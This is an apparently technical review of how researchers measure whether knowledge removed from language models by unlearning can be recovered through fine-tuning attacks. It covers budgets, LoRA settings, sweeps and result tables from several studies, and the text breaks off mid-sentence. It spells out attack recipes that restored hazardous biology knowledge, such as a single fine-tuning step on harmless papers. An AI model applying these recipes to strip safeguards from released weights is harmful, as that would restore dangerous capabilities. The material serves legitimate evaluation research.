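# Measuring how much unlearned knowledge can be recovered: attack budgets, hyperparameter sweeps and relearning curves

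## What a recovery experiment is and what must be specified

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a machine-learning model that has already been trained. A large language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well, and that text contains things somebody may later want removed. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists personal data, copyrighted works and knowledge that helps people do harm. The cleanest remedy would be to delete the material from the training data and retrain from scratch, but that costs too much for a large model, and outside auditors rarely have the data. Most unlearning methods therefore fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further, for a much shorter time.

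In a recovery experiment, a researcher trains the unlearned model a little more, as an attacker might, and measures how much of the knowledge comes back. The amount depends on how much training the researcher allows and how well they choose the settings, so a recovery figure means little unless both are reported.

### Hidden or removed

The obvious test of unlearning is to ask the model questions about the forbidden subject. A low score has two possible explanations: the information has left the weights, or it is still there and the model no longer produces it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the distinction an exact form. Take a question nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Write $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U(\theta)$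 for the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words: had the true year been 1949, the weights would have come out no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Nobody can compute this for a real model. What evaluators can do is try to get the knowledge out.

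An early case shows that a single score can mislead. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter novels. Their "Familiarity" score, based on GPT-4's grading of the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages, was 77% lower than for the original model. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the same fine-tuned model on short-answer Harry Potter trivia, and it did slightly better than the original. They also fine-tuned it on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, which raised its Familiarity score close to the original model's. This last result is ambiguous, because training on those sentences would teach a model something about Harry Potter even if it had never known the books.

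Much of the later work uses a test that reduces this ambiguity. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous material, but not the material itself. The current set has 3,668 questions according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), and the biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 according to *RippleBench* (2025). Each question has four answer options, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues also published an unlearning method, which lowered the model Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, did barely better than chance, and Li and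 colleagues took this as a sign that the method did more than mask the knowledge.

Fine-tuning produced a different result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model whose accuracy the same method had reduced to 29.9%. Training on five samples of text from outside the removed material raised its accuracy to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The model answered about 400 more questions correctly, and five samples could not have supplied those answers.

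### The data sets and the methods

The forget set is the data whose content the model should lose, and the retain set is the data on which it should still perform well. In the textbook definition, the two sets together make up all the training data, but with language models researchers usually use stand-in datasets. For WMDP-Bio, the forget set is a collection of biology papers, and the test is a separate list of questions. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set because they found that retaining biology text worked against the forgetting.

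A few unlearning methods recur throughout this literature:

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. Training normally lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text, and gradient ascent raises it.
- Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, so that the total loss is $-L_{\text{forget}}+c\,L_{\text{retain}}$, with $c$ setting how much weight the retained material gets.
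- RMU, which its inventors at first called CUT, pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and holds them steady on harmless text.
- Representation noising, or RepNoise, from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise across the model's layers, with the stated aim of withstanding later fine-tuning.

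### Three models to compare

A WMDP-Bio score above the chance level of 25% doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning failed, because a model could lose everything it learned from the forget set and still answer some questions from other training data. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long keyword from each question's correct answer appeared anywhere in the forget set. Only 46.1% of the computer-security questions had a match. The figure for biology was 92.9%, but many of those matches were coincidences of wording.

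A better zero point for measuring recovery is a model that never learned the target material, called the never-trained reference. The full comparison applies the same attack to this reference, the unlearned model, and the original model from before unlearning.

*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind. It uses TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so researchers can easily create a never-trained reference by leaving some of the authors out of the training data. The attack trains each model on half of the authors it should have forgotten, and the model is then tested on the other half. The score is extraction strength, which increases with how readily a model reproduces the memorised text. Each figure after the attack is a mean over three runs. NPO, a method related to gradient ascent, uses a reference model to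 limit how far the weights move.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.684 | 0.316 |
| Never-trained reference | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| Unlearned by NPO | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Unlearned by RMU | 0.029 | 0.195 |

Before the attack, the RMU model scores lower on the authors than the reference model, which was never trained on them. Afterwards it scores nearly three times as high as the reference, while the NPO model stays almost level with the reference. Training on one half of the authors also damages the original model's memory of the other half, cutting its score by more than half. The RMU model's score after the attack is therefore 29% of the original's score before the attack, but 62% of the original's score after the same attack. This is why Deeb and Roger divide by the original's score after the attack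 when they calculate their recovery rate.

The reference prevents the opposite mistake, counting new learning as recovery. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU's fictional authors existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of them. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. The model had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so the gain must have come from patterns that the questions share. A reference is much harder to obtain for real subjects, because it requires pretraining a model without the material, and most experiments on WMDP-Bio don't use one.

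### One attack, step by step

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a small attack on models that have unlearned 400 TOFU question-and-answer pairs.

The attacker first chooses training data, here a random 40 of the 400 pairs. This choice strongly affects how the result can be interpreted. Examples from the forget set make the strongest attack. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), training on forget and retain data together recovered the most for every unlearning method, and some models that looked robust to training on retain data alone had most of the content recovered when the attacker used both. But forget-set examples also contain answers. The attack trains on 40 pairs and measures recovery on all 400, so a tenth of the test covers what the attacker has just taught the model. Deeb and Roger avoid this by training on some facts and testing on others that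 nobody could infer from them.

Next the attacker decides which weights may change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. The common alternative is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to make fine-tuning cheaper. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

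If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains $4096\times4096=16{,}777{,}216$ numbers, while LoRA at $r=16$ trains $16\times(4096+4096)=131{,}072$, or 1/128 as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the attack begins from exactly the unlearned model. The correction $BA$ is the same size as $W$, but at $r=16$ it can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions.

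Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks were enough for ordinary adaptation tasks, but only experiments can show whether they are enough to undo unlearning. The phrase "a LoRA attack" also doesn't specify which matrices are corrected or how the correction is scaled. Hu and colleagues corrected only the matrices in the attention layers, while the attack in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also covers the feed-forward layers, with $r=16$ and $\alpha=32$, which doubles the correction. With the usual training algorithm, changing $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, so a report that gives only one of them does not specify the strength of the attack.

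Then comes the training. At each step the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the other way. Several settings govern those moves:

- The learning rate sets how large each move is. A typical value is $10^{-5}$.
- The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into moves. The simplest rule multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. Adam, and its variant AdamW, rescale the move for each weight using running averages of its recent gradients.
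- The schedule is the plan by which the learning rate changes during the run. Warm-up is an opening stretch in which it climbs from near zero. The TRIAGE attack warms up over the first 3% of steps and then declines in a straight line.
- The seed is the number that fixes the run's randomness, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of $A$.

The learning rate, its schedule and the other optimizer settings must be specified because they can change the result. If the learning rate decays linearly to zero, its average is about half the peak that a paper quotes, so a decaying and a constant schedule, both reported as $10^{-5}$, can differ by a factor of two in how far they could push the weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports that a learning rate that is too small recovers nothing and one that is too large wrecks the model, and that three of the five optimizer settings it tried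 did not amount to an attack. Anyone who had run only one of those three would have concluded that the unlearning held.

Limited evidence suggests that seeds affect recovery more than ordinary scores. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* compared two unlearning methods over three seeds. The difference between the methods was 0.100 (standard deviation 0.003) in the unlearning score and 0.101 (standard deviation 0.032) in recovery, so the recovery difference varied about ten times as much across seeds.

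Finally, the attacker tests the model, ideally during the attack as well as at the end. The attack on the 40 pairs runs for 64 steps, and the attacker measures recovery at the start and after steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Together, these measurements form a relearning curve.

### The budget

The attack budget is everything the attacker may spend. Rosati and colleagues define a viable defence as one that forces the attacker to take more training steps than they can afford, which makes any claim of robustness a claim about some particular budget. Papers often describe the budget by its number of steps, and steps alone say little. The quantities fit together like this:

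$$\text{presentations}=\text{steps}\times\text{batch size},\qquad \text{epochs}=\frac{\text{presentations}}{\text{distinct examples}}$$

A presentation is one example shown to the model once, and an epoch is one full pass through the attacker's data. With 64 steps and a batch size of 4, the attack on TOFU makes 256 presentations. It has only 40 distinct examples, so it runs for 6.4 epochs. Another attacker might use the same steps and batch size to present 256 different examples once each. That attack would use roughly the same compute, but the attacker would have more than six times as much information about the target. If the experiment is meant to find out what remained in the weights, the number of distinct examples matters at least as much as the number of steps.

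Examples vary in length, so a careful report also gives the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At an average of 200 tokens per example, 256 presentations total 51,200 tokens. With long documents, the total could be many times higher. Compute, the amount of arithmetic, grows with the number of tokens and the size of the model. LoRA reduces compute somewhat, but by less than it reduces the number of trained parameters, because every example still passes through the whole model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA trained about 25% faster than full fine-tuning and cut memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

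Reports most easily leave out trial runs. An attacker who tries 40 combinations of learning rate, batch size and schedule for 64 steps each, then reports only the best run, has trained for 2,560 steps in total. Repeating an attack over many settings is called a hyperparameter sweep. A real attacker with a copy of the weights can keep sweeping as long as their money lasts, so an evaluator has good reason to sweep too and to state the number of runs.

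### The strongest attack within the budget

All of this allows a definition of what a recovery experiment tries to measure. Let $M$ be the unlearned model, $\mathcal{A}(B)$ the set of all attacks that cost no more than budget $B$, and $a(M)$ the model that results from attack $a$. Let $\mathrm{acc}$ be accuracy on the removed knowledge, $u$ a score for general usefulness, and $\delta$ the share of usefulness the attacker can bear to lose. The quantity sought is

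$$R^*(B)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(B)}\ \mathrm{acc}(a(M))\quad\text{subject to}\quad u(a(M))\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,u(M).$$

A recovery experiment estimates the highest accuracy that any attack within the budget can recover while the model stays useful. Deeb and Roger define the developer's task as finding the unlearning method for which the best attack recovers the least accuracy.

The condition on usefulness follows *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the most damaging result among runs where the model loses at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. *TamperBench* studies models that should refuse harmful requests, and without the condition it found models that complied readily but had lost much of the ability that would make compliance dangerous. The condition matters less for factual questions, since a badly damaged model tends to guess, but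 it still rules out a model that has become good at one test and useless for everything else.

An evaluator can try only some of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}(B)$, so the best result found is a lower bound on $R^*(B)$. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about tests that only feed prompts to a model, where the worst behaviour found is a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. The same logic applies to fine-tuning. If three attacks reach 31%, 34% and 58%, then $R^*(B)$ is at least 58%, and the two weaker results don't change that. If all three stop at 31%, the knowledge may be gone, or a fourth attack might have recovered it.

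The bound applies to true accuracy, but a measured score also depends on luck. If 40 runs all leave a model guessing, and their guesses are independent, the best run will score around 27.6% on the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio and around 32% on a test of 157 questions, the size of the test sets Deeb and Roger use. An evaluator can avoid mistaking such luck for recovery by choosing the best run on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

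### Where the idea came from

Recovery experiments predate language-model unlearning. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) tested ways to make image classifiers forget information, such as the face of one of ten celebrities. Gradient ascent seemed to succeed completely, because the network misclassified every picture of that person, just as a network trained without the person did. Simply deleting the output for that person seemed equally successful, although it leaves the rest of the network intact.

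To tell these apart from real forgetting, Golatkar and colleagues trained the networks on the forgotten pictures again and counted the epochs until the loss reached a fixed threshold, which they called the re-learn time. The gradient-ascent network reached the threshold quickly. Networks with carefully chosen noise added to their weights took longer, closer to the time of a network that had never seen the pictures.

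Comparing relearning with training from scratch was easy for small image classifiers, but researchers often omitted this comparison when they applied the method to language models. Deeb and Roger object that, without a baseline, counting fine-tuning steps cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, and that some defences work by slowing fine-tuning. Researchers can still make the comparison when models are small enough to train from scratch. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on sequences generated by known rules, suppressed some of the rules by fine-tuning, and compared how quickly the networks relearned them with how quickly the same architecture learned them from random weights. Soon after suppression, the networks relearned most levels of rules much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared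 when the suppressing fine-tuning continued long enough.

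## Small fixed budgets: the 2025 tampering study and the TRIAGE evaluation

Many recovery experiments apply the same short attack, or the same few, to every unlearned model. In 2025 Che and colleagues did this with eight unlearning methods and reported that 16 steps of fine-tuning could reverse every method that left the model useful. Such a quick recovery is good evidence that a method only hid the knowledge. The results are harder to interpret when a quick attack fails, or when it recovers more knowledge from one model than from another.

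### Sixteen steps or fewer

Che and colleagues started from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to remove the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. For most methods, they trained the model on 1,600 passages from hazardous biology papers and a retain set of up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia. They saved eight versions of the model per method and added one model that another team had released, for a total of 65.

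Three of the methods were gradient difference, RMU and RepNoise. The other five work as follows:

- RMU+LAT is RMU with an adversary that disturbs the model's activations during unlearning to bring the knowledge back.
- ELM trains the model to imitate one that is ignorant of the subject.
- RR, or representation rerouting, turns the activations on hazardous text at right angles to their old direction.
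- TAR, or tamper attack resistance, rehearses fine-tuning attacks during unlearning and trains the model to withstand them.
- PB&J looks for changes to the activations that do the most damage on the forget set and the least elsewhere.

An unlearning score picks out the best version from each method:

$$S=\frac{\text{drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy}-\text{drop in usefulness}}{\text{original WMDP-Bio accuracy}-\text{accuracy from guessing}}$$

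A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on WMDP-Bio and has lost no usefulness elsewhere. Half of the usefulness measure comes from MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers, and the rest from two multiple-choice exams. The table gives the unlearning score for each method's best version, followed by that version's accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
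|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Prompt attacks, which only search for better wording, raised accuracy by at most 14 points. Tampering attacks, which change the weights or the internal activations, raised it by more than 30 points against every method except TAR. For RR, the method with the highest unlearning score, prompt attacks raised accuracy by 2 points and tampering attacks raised it by 40. Fine-tuning was an especially effective kind of tampering. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of a LoRA attack and a full fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of five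 prompt attacks.

Four of the nine fine-tuning attacks used full fine-tuning and five used LoRA. Che and colleagues describe all nine as using at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes four attacks with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. One of those entries also lists 25 steps for two epochs of 400 examples in batches of 16, which would take 50 steps. Only the other five attacks can therefore support the claim about 16 steps.

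The shortest and most striking of these attacks takes a single step of full fine-tuning on 64 passages from harmless biology papers. It raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points (about 320 questions) for six of the eight methods. The passages totaled at most 32,768 tokens and were not about the hazardous material, so it is hard to see how the model could have learned those answers from them. A single step may still change the model substantially. Full fine-tuning updates all eight billion weights, and if the optimizer was Adam, the first step moves nearly every one by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient.

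Three of the study's LoRA attacks differ only in their text, which is hazardous biology, harmless biology or Wikipedia. Each uses 400 examples' worth of training, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. When Che and colleagues grouped attacks by which models they worked against, fine-tuning on Wikipedia was in the same group as the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. It also behaved much like pruning, which deletes the least important weights. Fine-tuning on biology behaved differently. An attacker therefore doesn't need the forget set, but text from the same field seems to matter. The Wikipedia attack may also have been weaker because the unlearning had used Wikipedia as its retain set. The model had already trained on that kind of text while its biology scores were falling, so more of it may have done little to move the weights back.

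### Why success says more than failure

An attack that fits within a small budget also fits within any larger one, so $R^*(B)$, the highest accuracy that any attack within budget $B$ can recover, never falls as $B$ grows. If 16 steps recover 66%, an attacker with 16,000 steps can recover at least 66% by stopping early. A small budget also weakens the main rival explanation, that the attack taught the model something new, because a few dozen passages can contain only a limited number of facts.

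Neither argument works in reverse. If 16 steps recover nothing, $R^*$ may still be high at 100 steps, or at 16 steps with a better learning rate. The failed attacks on TAR, for example, are weak evidence that it is robust. The best tampering result against it is 36%, and Che and colleagues report that only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks gained more than 10 points (their summary table puts the largest gain at 8). But TAR trains against a simulated attacker, which takes 16 steps in their version, and five of the nine attacks are no longer than that. The TAR model also scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and its text was often not fluent, so Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable.

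### The argument for one cheap attack

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, from September 2026, defends using a single small attack. TRIAGE measures what unlearning changes inside a model, and the relearning attack is a check on those measurements. The attacker trains on 50 documents from the forget set for five epochs, in batches of four, with LoRA at $r=16$ and a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The paper also sets a limit of 500 steps, but the limit has no effect if each document is one example, because five epochs then take about 63 steps.

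The paper argues that a relearning attack should use little data and few steps, so that the result reflects how easily the knowledge comes back rather than how much compute the attacker used. Because every model faces the same budget, the gains are comparable across methods. The learning rate is at the low end of the range in which earlier studies usually obtained recovery, $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. The paper says that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and that its conclusions concern only the ordering of the models at this budget.

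There are good reasons to use a small fixed budget. The evaluation attacks 11 methods on four base models, which makes 44 runs, and a sweep of 40 settings would turn them into 1,760. Tuning the attack separately for each method could also make one method look weaker only because its attack was tuned more thoroughly. And some developers mainly want to know whether a casual user with a few documents could undo the unlearning, which a small attack is the right way to test.

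Even ranking the methods requires assumptions. If a model unlearned with method A recovers less than one unlearned with method B after 63 steps, A is more robust at other budgets only if the two relearning curves do not cross. The chosen setting must also not favor one of the methods, as a 16-step attack favors TAR. Steps are also a poor measure of strength, so attacks with the same number of steps can differ in how strong they are. One of the LoRA attacks by Che and colleagues takes 16 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Adding up the learning rates over all the steps gives a rough limit on how far Adam can move a weight. By that measure, their attack could move a weight between two and a half and five times as far as the TRIAGE attack, depending on its schedule, in a quarter of the steps.

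### What the TRIAGE ordering measures

On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack was strong enough to create a different problem. The original model scores 69.8% on WMDP-Bio and 65.7% on general knowledge, which is measured as accuracy on the parts of MMLU outside biology and computer security. The table adds three methods. Adaptive-RMU and SimNPO are variants of RMU and NPO, and DPO trains the model to prefer a substitute answer to the original one.

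| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack | Gain in points | General knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 41.8 | 61.4% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 36.5 | 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 19.5 | 60.8% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 16.5 | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 5.7 | 64.1% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 2.5 | 24.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 0.0 | 26.8% |

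*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* orders the models by their gain, averaged over biology and computer security. Adaptive-RMU has the largest gain and DPO one of the smallest, but this doesn't show that Adaptive-RMU is easier to reverse, because the attack restored practically everything in all of the first five models. They finish within about a point of one another and of the original model, and the sampling error on a score near 70% from 1,273 questions is about 1.3 points. Their gains differ only because their starting scores differ, and the order of the gains is exactly the reverse of the order of the starting scores. DPO has a small gain because it had removed little to begin with. A shorter attack, or measurements taken during this one, might have shown which of the five recovered first.

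TRIAGE measures how much unlearning changed the model's gradients on the forgotten text. The paper reports that, among the eight methods that did not wreck the model, larger changes went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.76). This positive correlation depends on three methods that barely altered the model and so left nothing to recover. The published figures for the other five give a correlation of about −0.4, which does not support a positive relationship, though five points are too few to establish a negative one.

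A bigger attack budget could change the results in the bottom two rows, for gradient ascent and gradient difference. Both methods reduced the model to guessing at nearly everything, and the paper rightly attributes their small gains under attack to this collapse and not to robustness. But those small gains don't show whether the biology knowledge survives. On a different base model, Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent also cut accuracy on general knowledge to 26%, yet the same attack raised accuracy on the forgotten subjects by an average of 16.5 points. Gradient difference left Zephyr-7B with the same pre-attack scores on those subjects as gradient ascent did, but its gain was only 0.3 points. So a collapsed model can still hold a good deal of recoverable knowledge, which a single small attack may miss.

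### When the attacker trains the same matrices

All 11 methods that the TRIAGE attack targets unlearn through LoRA with $r=16$, on the same attention and feed-forward matrices that the attacker then trains, also at $r=16$. The paper mentions this match but does not discuss how it biases the results.

It favours the attacker. Suppose that unlearning changed a matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta$. At $r=16$, $\Delta$ and the attacker's correction obey the same limit of 16 independent directions, so $-\Delta$ is one of the corrections the attacker could learn, and it would restore $W$ exactly:

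$$(W+\Delta)+(-\Delta)=W$$

This correction always exists, but 63 steps on 50 documents may not find it. A method that unlearns by full fine-tuning can spread its changes over many more directions, and in that case no correction at $r=16$ can cancel them exactly. Such a method might look more robust under the TRIAGE attack than the same method using LoRA, even if it removed no more knowledge.

Every method attacked in TRIAGE used LoRA, so the comparison is even in this respect. But the ordering may not carry over to the methods as originally designed. RMU, for instance, originally updates the weights directly. Results from Che and colleagues, who followed the original designs, weakly suggest that this matters. The three methods that unlearned through LoRA (gradient difference, ELM and RR) ended between 66% and 71% after the best tampering attack, and the five that did not ended between 36%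 and 65%. The two groups are only a point apart at the closest, and the methods differ in many other ways, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. One could test this with little compute by unlearning with the same method with and without LoRA, then running the same attack on each model.

### Reporting the worst epoch

A fixed attack can be measured at several points during fine-tuning. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) fine-tuned each unlearned model for ten epochs and reported its highest score during the run, reasoning that a real attacker would keep the best version. This treats every stopping point as a separate attack and adds almost no work beyond the testing. It also captures recovery when an attack succeeds early and then damages the model.

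The WMDP-Bio experiment used 189 of the benchmark's questions, all with short answers, and three plain statements of the fact behind each one. The model was trained to unlearn the statements for all 189 questions. The attacker then received the 282 statements for 94 of the questions, and the test used the other 95. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so it can show partial recovery even when the model's chosen answer doesn't change. Ten epochs on 282 statements make 2,820 presentations, more than 11 times as many as in the TRIAGE attack, but the difference in tokens is much smaller because the statements are single sentences.

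Sondej and colleagues also held side effects constant by stopping each unlearning run once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted a set distance from the original model's. This prevented a method from appearing robust because it had damaged the model, as happens with gradient ascent in the TRIAGE results. Under these rules, their own method, RepSelect, lowered the answer probability after the attack by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods, across three base models and five datasets.

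In this experiment, Sondej and colleagues tuned the defender's settings but not the attacker's. For every method, they ran 30 trials with different unlearning settings, attacked the model from each trial, and looked for the settings that left the lowest score after the attack. All the methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair, and RepSelect keeps most of its lead in the median trial as well as in the best ten. But the absolute scores come from models tuned against this particular attack, and an attacker who could also tune might do better.

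RepSelect finds the directions in which the model's gradients on the forget set are strongest, which ordinary text largely shares, and damps them before changing the weights. In a simulated attack of 50 steps, Sondej and colleagues found that 34% of the attacker's change across the directions they analysed fell in the 50 strongest. The share was 33% to 41% for the older unlearning methods' edits and about 6% for RepSelect's. RepSelect therefore mostly avoids the directions that fine-tuning changes first, where the older methods put their edits. That could make the removal durable, or a short attack may end before it reaches the edit.

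They tested the second possibility with an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and concentrates on the weaker directions. On WMDP-Bio with Llama-3.1-8B, the answer probability was 0.017 before any attack, and it peaked at 0.033 under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.023 under the informed attack. This counts in RepSelect's favour, but the informed attack reused the hyperparameters from the ordinary one. It may have been too weak, because damping the strongest part of the gradient may require a higher learning rate.

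### Subtracting what any model would learn

None of these three experiments includes a never-trained reference. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built one into their relearning score. They worked with TOFU's invented authors and trained the reference on the retain set alone. Their attack is again small and fixed: one epoch on the 400 forget-set examples in batches of 32, or 13 steps, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The attacker trains on the very facts that the test covers, so any model will improve. The score compares the two improvements:

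$$R=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{gain of the never-trained reference}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}}\right)$$

If the unlearned model gains no more than the reference, $R$ is 1. If it gains twice as much, $R$ is 0.5, which suggests that half of its gain was recovery and half was fresh learning.

Dorna and colleagues use this score to rate measures of knowledge rather than unlearning methods. They started with about 400 unlearned models and, for each measure, attacked those that were still useful and scored as successfully unlearned. A low $R$ means that models that scored as unlearned still held the knowledge. The results ranged from 0.40 for MinK++, which tests whether a model was trained on a given text, to 0.98 for the probability of a reworded correct answer. Extraction strength scored 0.68. Even with a fixed attack, the apparent amount of hidden knowledge depends heavily on the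 test used before and after it.

The ratio also shares a weakness with the TRIAGE gains: it depends on where each model starts. In the TOFU comparison in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, the attack raised the never-trained reference from 0.060 to 0.070 and the model unlearned by gradient ascent from 0.029 to 0.085. The two finished close together, but $R=0.010/0.056$, or about 0.18. More than half of the unlearned model's gain only brought it up to the reference's starting level.

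## Retraining on some facts to recover others

A reference model that was never trained on the facts is one way to separate recovered knowledge from what the attack itself teaches. In 2024, Deeb and Roger instead trained the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on others that can't be inferred from them. If the model answers those correctly, it must have kept the answers in its weights.

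### Two groups of facts

The developer of an unlearning method starts with a set of facts to remove from the model. The facts must be independent, meaning that someone who had all but one of them, plus the rest of the training data, still could not guess the missing one. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The developer randomly divides the facts into two groups, T and V, and unlearns both. The attacker gets the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V. Deeb and Roger call their attack retraining on T, or RTT.

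RTT relies on the model having hidden all the facts in much the same way. Suppose unlearning has made a model answer wrongly whenever a question asks for a twentieth-century date. Training on the correct dates in T weakens that tendency, so the model can also give the dates in V. Because T contains no answers to V, the attacker can train on hundreds of facts for several epochs without leaking the answers, whereas other relearning tests have to stay small to avoid leaking them.

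The developer wants a method that leaves the attacker with as little as possible:

$$U^*=\arg\min_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

The innermost term is the accuracy on V after unlearning T and V together from the original weights $\theta$ and then attacking with T alone. This accuracy is averaged over random splits. The attacker picks the attack that maximizes the average, and the developer picks the unlearning method $U$ that minimizes this maximum. RTT is only one attack, so its result is a lower bound on what the best attacker could recover.

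Accuracy on V also says something about the strict definition of removal, $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, under which the weights reveal nothing about the true answer $Y$. If each of the four options was equally likely to be correct, and T gives nothing away, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

$$I(U(\theta);Y)\ \ge\ 2-h(p)-(1-p)\log_2 3\ \text{ bits},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy on V and $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. At 25% accuracy the right-hand side is zero. At 63% it is about 0.46 bits per question, out of the 2 bits it takes to pick one option from four. A high score therefore proves that information survived. A score near chance proves nothing, although Deeb and Roger reasonably take it as a sign that little is left.

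### Four sets of facts

The design requires facts that are independent, already known to the model, and similar to what developers want to remove. No single set was ideal in all three respects, so Deeb and Roger used four.

| Set | Facts | How the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Twentieth-century events and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten subject groups with little overlap | Pretraining | Five of the ten groups |
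| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and computer-security questions from WMDP | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning | Some of the MMLU groups |

The original WMDP questions were not independent of each other. Two of them, for example, ask what the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee does, so one in T would give away the other in V. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test a skill rather than a fact, and then any question that software rated as too similar to another. This cut the set from 3,260 questions to 785. Most of the removed questions were not true duplicates, but Deeb and Roger preferred losing good questions to keeping ones that gave away answers to others.

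Each set has five parts of 157 questions. Four parts, or 628 questions, form T, and the fifth forms V. The unlearning uses plain statements of the facts, which GPT-4o wrote from the questions, while the attack and the test use multiple choice. A method that removes a fact should remove it in every format, so this is a fair demand. But it also means that RTT gives the model practice at multiple-choice questions, which could raise its score without recovering anything. The recovery rate allows for this by dividing by the original model's accuracy after the same practice:

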